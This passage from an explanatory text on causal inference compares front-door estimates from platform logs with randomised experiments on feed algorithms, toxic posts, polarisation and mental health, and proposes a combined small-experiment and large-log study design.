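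The experiments randomise an early mediator, similar to the intended top slots, and let people's tastes affect what they do next. They can therefore check the link from slots to attitudes, including the part that depends on people's choices. Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who claim that algorithms polarise people. That seems too strong for feeds in general, since each participant saw only about 15 altered recommendations on average, while a regular feed user may see thousands of posts a month. Their result also does not contradict the *Science* study, which measured a different outcome. Someone can come to dislike the other party more without changing their views on taxes or immigration.

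#### Toxic posts and mental health

The most surprising result is that people had worse mental health when toxic content was hidden from their feeds. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, gave 664 people a browser extension for Facebook, X and Reddit. For a random part of the group, it hid posts and comments that a classifier scored as toxic. Six weeks later, an index of anxiety and depression symptoms was 0.15 standard deviations higher among people with the filter than among the others, with a standard error of 0.05. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12.1 percentage points.

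Like the *Science* study, this experiment randomises M, but it found that toxic posts lowered distress, whereas the running example assumes they raise it. If a front-door study of similar people found that hostile posts raised distress, the analyst should first suspect that something confounds exposure and distress.

In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment, some people in the control group had an extension that hid equally many posts at random. This had no effect on their mental health, so the harm did not come from a shorter or interrupted feed. Symptoms were still elevated in a follow-up survey twelve weeks after the start. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for people who got more of their posts from peers. The harm was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook but only 0.01 for people who mainly used Reddit, where communities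 form around topics. They conclude that hiding a friend's angry post also hides what that friend is thinking about.

An algorithmic feed adds posts from strangers, whereas the filter removed friends' posts too. If hostile posts from friends keep people connected and hostile posts from strangers do not, a mediator that counts all hostile posts together combines posts with different effects. An analyst should count the two kinds separately, and a future experiment should hide them separately. The sample was also fairly small and limited to people who used social media on a desktop computer and were willing to install an extension.

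The paper contrasts its result with experiments that removed all access to a platform. In one by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher. If using Facebook lowers well-being even though its toxic posts do not, the harm must come from something else, such as comparing oneself with others. The studies covered different people and years, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives good reason to doubt that toxic posts account for a feed's whole effect on distress.

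#### Algorithmic against chronological feeds

Gauthier and colleagues randomised the treatment in the running example by assigning people to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted their views on some political issues in a conservative direction, but the reverse move had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected hostility between the parties.

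This experiment randomises X, so it can check a front-door estimate of the whole effect. Its data on what the feeds contained also help to check the link from feed to exposure. One explanation for the asymmetry is that people on the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists and still followed them after returning to the chronological feed. In an observational log, some people on the chronological feed will also follow accounts they found through the algorithm, so adjusting for follows would remove part of the algorithm's past effect.

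The experiments with Meta that Bak-Coleman and colleagues review found almost no effect on political attitudes. Researchers who found a large effect of the feed on hostility using the front-door criterion would therefore need to explain why experiments had missed it.

### What experiments miss

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think such an explanation is often available. They compare social media to a power grid. Suppose engineers suspect that surges in demand cause blackouts, and test this by creating surges at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails. If they create surges at many substations, the whole grid fails, including the control substations. Neither experiment finds a difference between the groups, although surges do cause blackouts.

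Short experiments can also produce estimates with the wrong sign. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial could suggest that smoking is good for them. The harm from toxicity filtering could conceivably be a similar withdrawal effect, although it lasted longer than two weeks.

A front-door study avoids few of these problems:

| Problem | Experiment on individual users | Front-door study of individual users' logs |
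|---|---|---|
| Effects on a whole society | Cannot measure them | Cannot measure them either |
| Lasting effects of past use | Leaving a feed may not undo what it did | The same, unless the log covers people choosing a feed for the first time |
| Effects that take years | Few experiments last long enough | Logs may cover years, but the analyst needs the ranker's inputs throughout |
| Effects on friends | People in the control group still see what their friends share | The same, and friends can also confound exposure with distress |

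Logs have the advantage of covering a long period. But as the earlier calculations showed, each added week makes overlap harder to achieve and gives users' tastes more chances to influence the slots through clicks.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also point out that experiments disagree with one another. Deactivating Facebook reduced polarisation in one study but increased animosity towards other groups in another. Studies that use uneven access to the internet or social media as a natural experiment have more consistently found harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues attribute such conflicts to the complexity of social systems. This may be right for elections or social movements, but confounding is a simpler explanation when an observational study and an experiment disagree about the same individual effect over the same few weeks. In that case, the experimental estimate should usually take precedence.

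#### When the recommender reacts

The comparison is also harder when the ranker learns. In the sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues, randomly boosting videos that told people to go to bed increased late-night use, apparently because the ranker learned from people's reactions.

The experiment randomised M, since the boost changed which videos were likely to appear. Researchers can use it to check the link from those slots to later use, but not to distress, which the experiment did not measure. The result also depends on when researchers measure it. A test that ended on the first night would have captured how people responded to a reminder, but missed how the ranker adjusted to their behaviour. Luo and colleagues avoided this by following users for two months.

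A short experiment estimates the effect of exposure before the ranker has changed much, while a long one also includes the effect of the ranker adapting to the change in exposure. A front-door study may estimate either, depending on whether it measures feed slots over one day or several weeks. An analyst who compares a one-week experiment with six weeks of logs could therefore find a difference even if both estimates are correct.

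Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend running experiments for longer and recruiting whole sections of a network, so that friends get the same feed. They also recommend experiments that add features as well as experiments that remove them. These changes would make experiments better benchmarks, but also more expensive.

### Combining a small test with a large log

An experiment on exposure can need far fewer participants than an experiment on feeds, because exposure has a larger effect on distress. In the running example, heavy exposure raises the chance of distress by 0.10, while the feed raises it by only 0.04. The analyst can estimate the effect of exposure in a small experiment with surveys, then use the platform's records to estimate how much the feed changes exposure, without further surveys.

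Gupta and colleagues developed a way to combine one dataset that records confounders with another that records mediators. It worked well in simulations, where both datasets were sound. When they split the job-training data the same way, the combined estimate had a higher mean squared error (123,100) than the front-door estimate alone (115,100). Combining two observational datasets does not remove a bias they share, so at least one dataset needs to come from a randomised experiment.

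A platform could run the following study over six weeks:

1. Identify people on both feeds whose lists would normally contain many hostile posts.
2. Randomly choose half of 2,000 such people and move most of the hostile posts out of their top slots. Move equally many other posts for the rest, so that both groups have altered lists. This only lowers exposure, which is easier to defend ethically than raising it.
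3. Keep the change in place for all six weeks, and give both groups the K6 at the end.
4. Assign another 20,000 people to the two feeds at random, record their intended slots, and do not survey them.
5. Compare the results with a front-door analysis of people outside both tests in the same six weeks.

In the version of the running example where taste directly raises exposure, the log alone gives a difference in exposure of 0.58 and an effect of exposure on distress of 0.207, so the front-door estimate is 0.58 × 0.207 = 0.120. In the small test, about 45% of people with the usual lists would be distressed, against 35% of those with milder ones. This difference of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.022, is far below the log's 0.207, so the analyst would know that something confounds exposure and distress. Among the 20,000 people assigned to feeds, the difference in exposure would be 0.40 instead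 of 0.58.

Multiplying the two experimental results gives the true effect, 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.023 to 0.057. If the platform had instead assigned 2,000 people to feeds and surveyed them, the interval would have run from about 0 to 0.08. Matching the precision of the combined design would take about 11,000 surveys.

The combined estimate still requires full mediation, although the records of the 20,000 people can help rule out some routes that bypass exposure. Multiplying the two averages also gives the wrong answer if the people whose exposure changes most are unusually sensitive to hostile posts. The analyst can reduce this problem by doing the calculation separately for groups with similar W, but people within a group may still differ in ways the log does not record.

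The large log is most useful after the test. Suppose adjusting for the ranker's inputs lowers the log's estimate of the link from exposure to distress from 0.207 to about 0.10, in line with the test. The analyst then has some reason to trust the same adjustment in other months, or for groups too small to test. If the adjusted estimate stays near 0.207, the analyst should use the experimental estimate for that link and take only the exposure records from the log. Either way, the platform should repeat the small test after any major change to the ranker, because a new ranker may use information about taste that the old adjustment omits.
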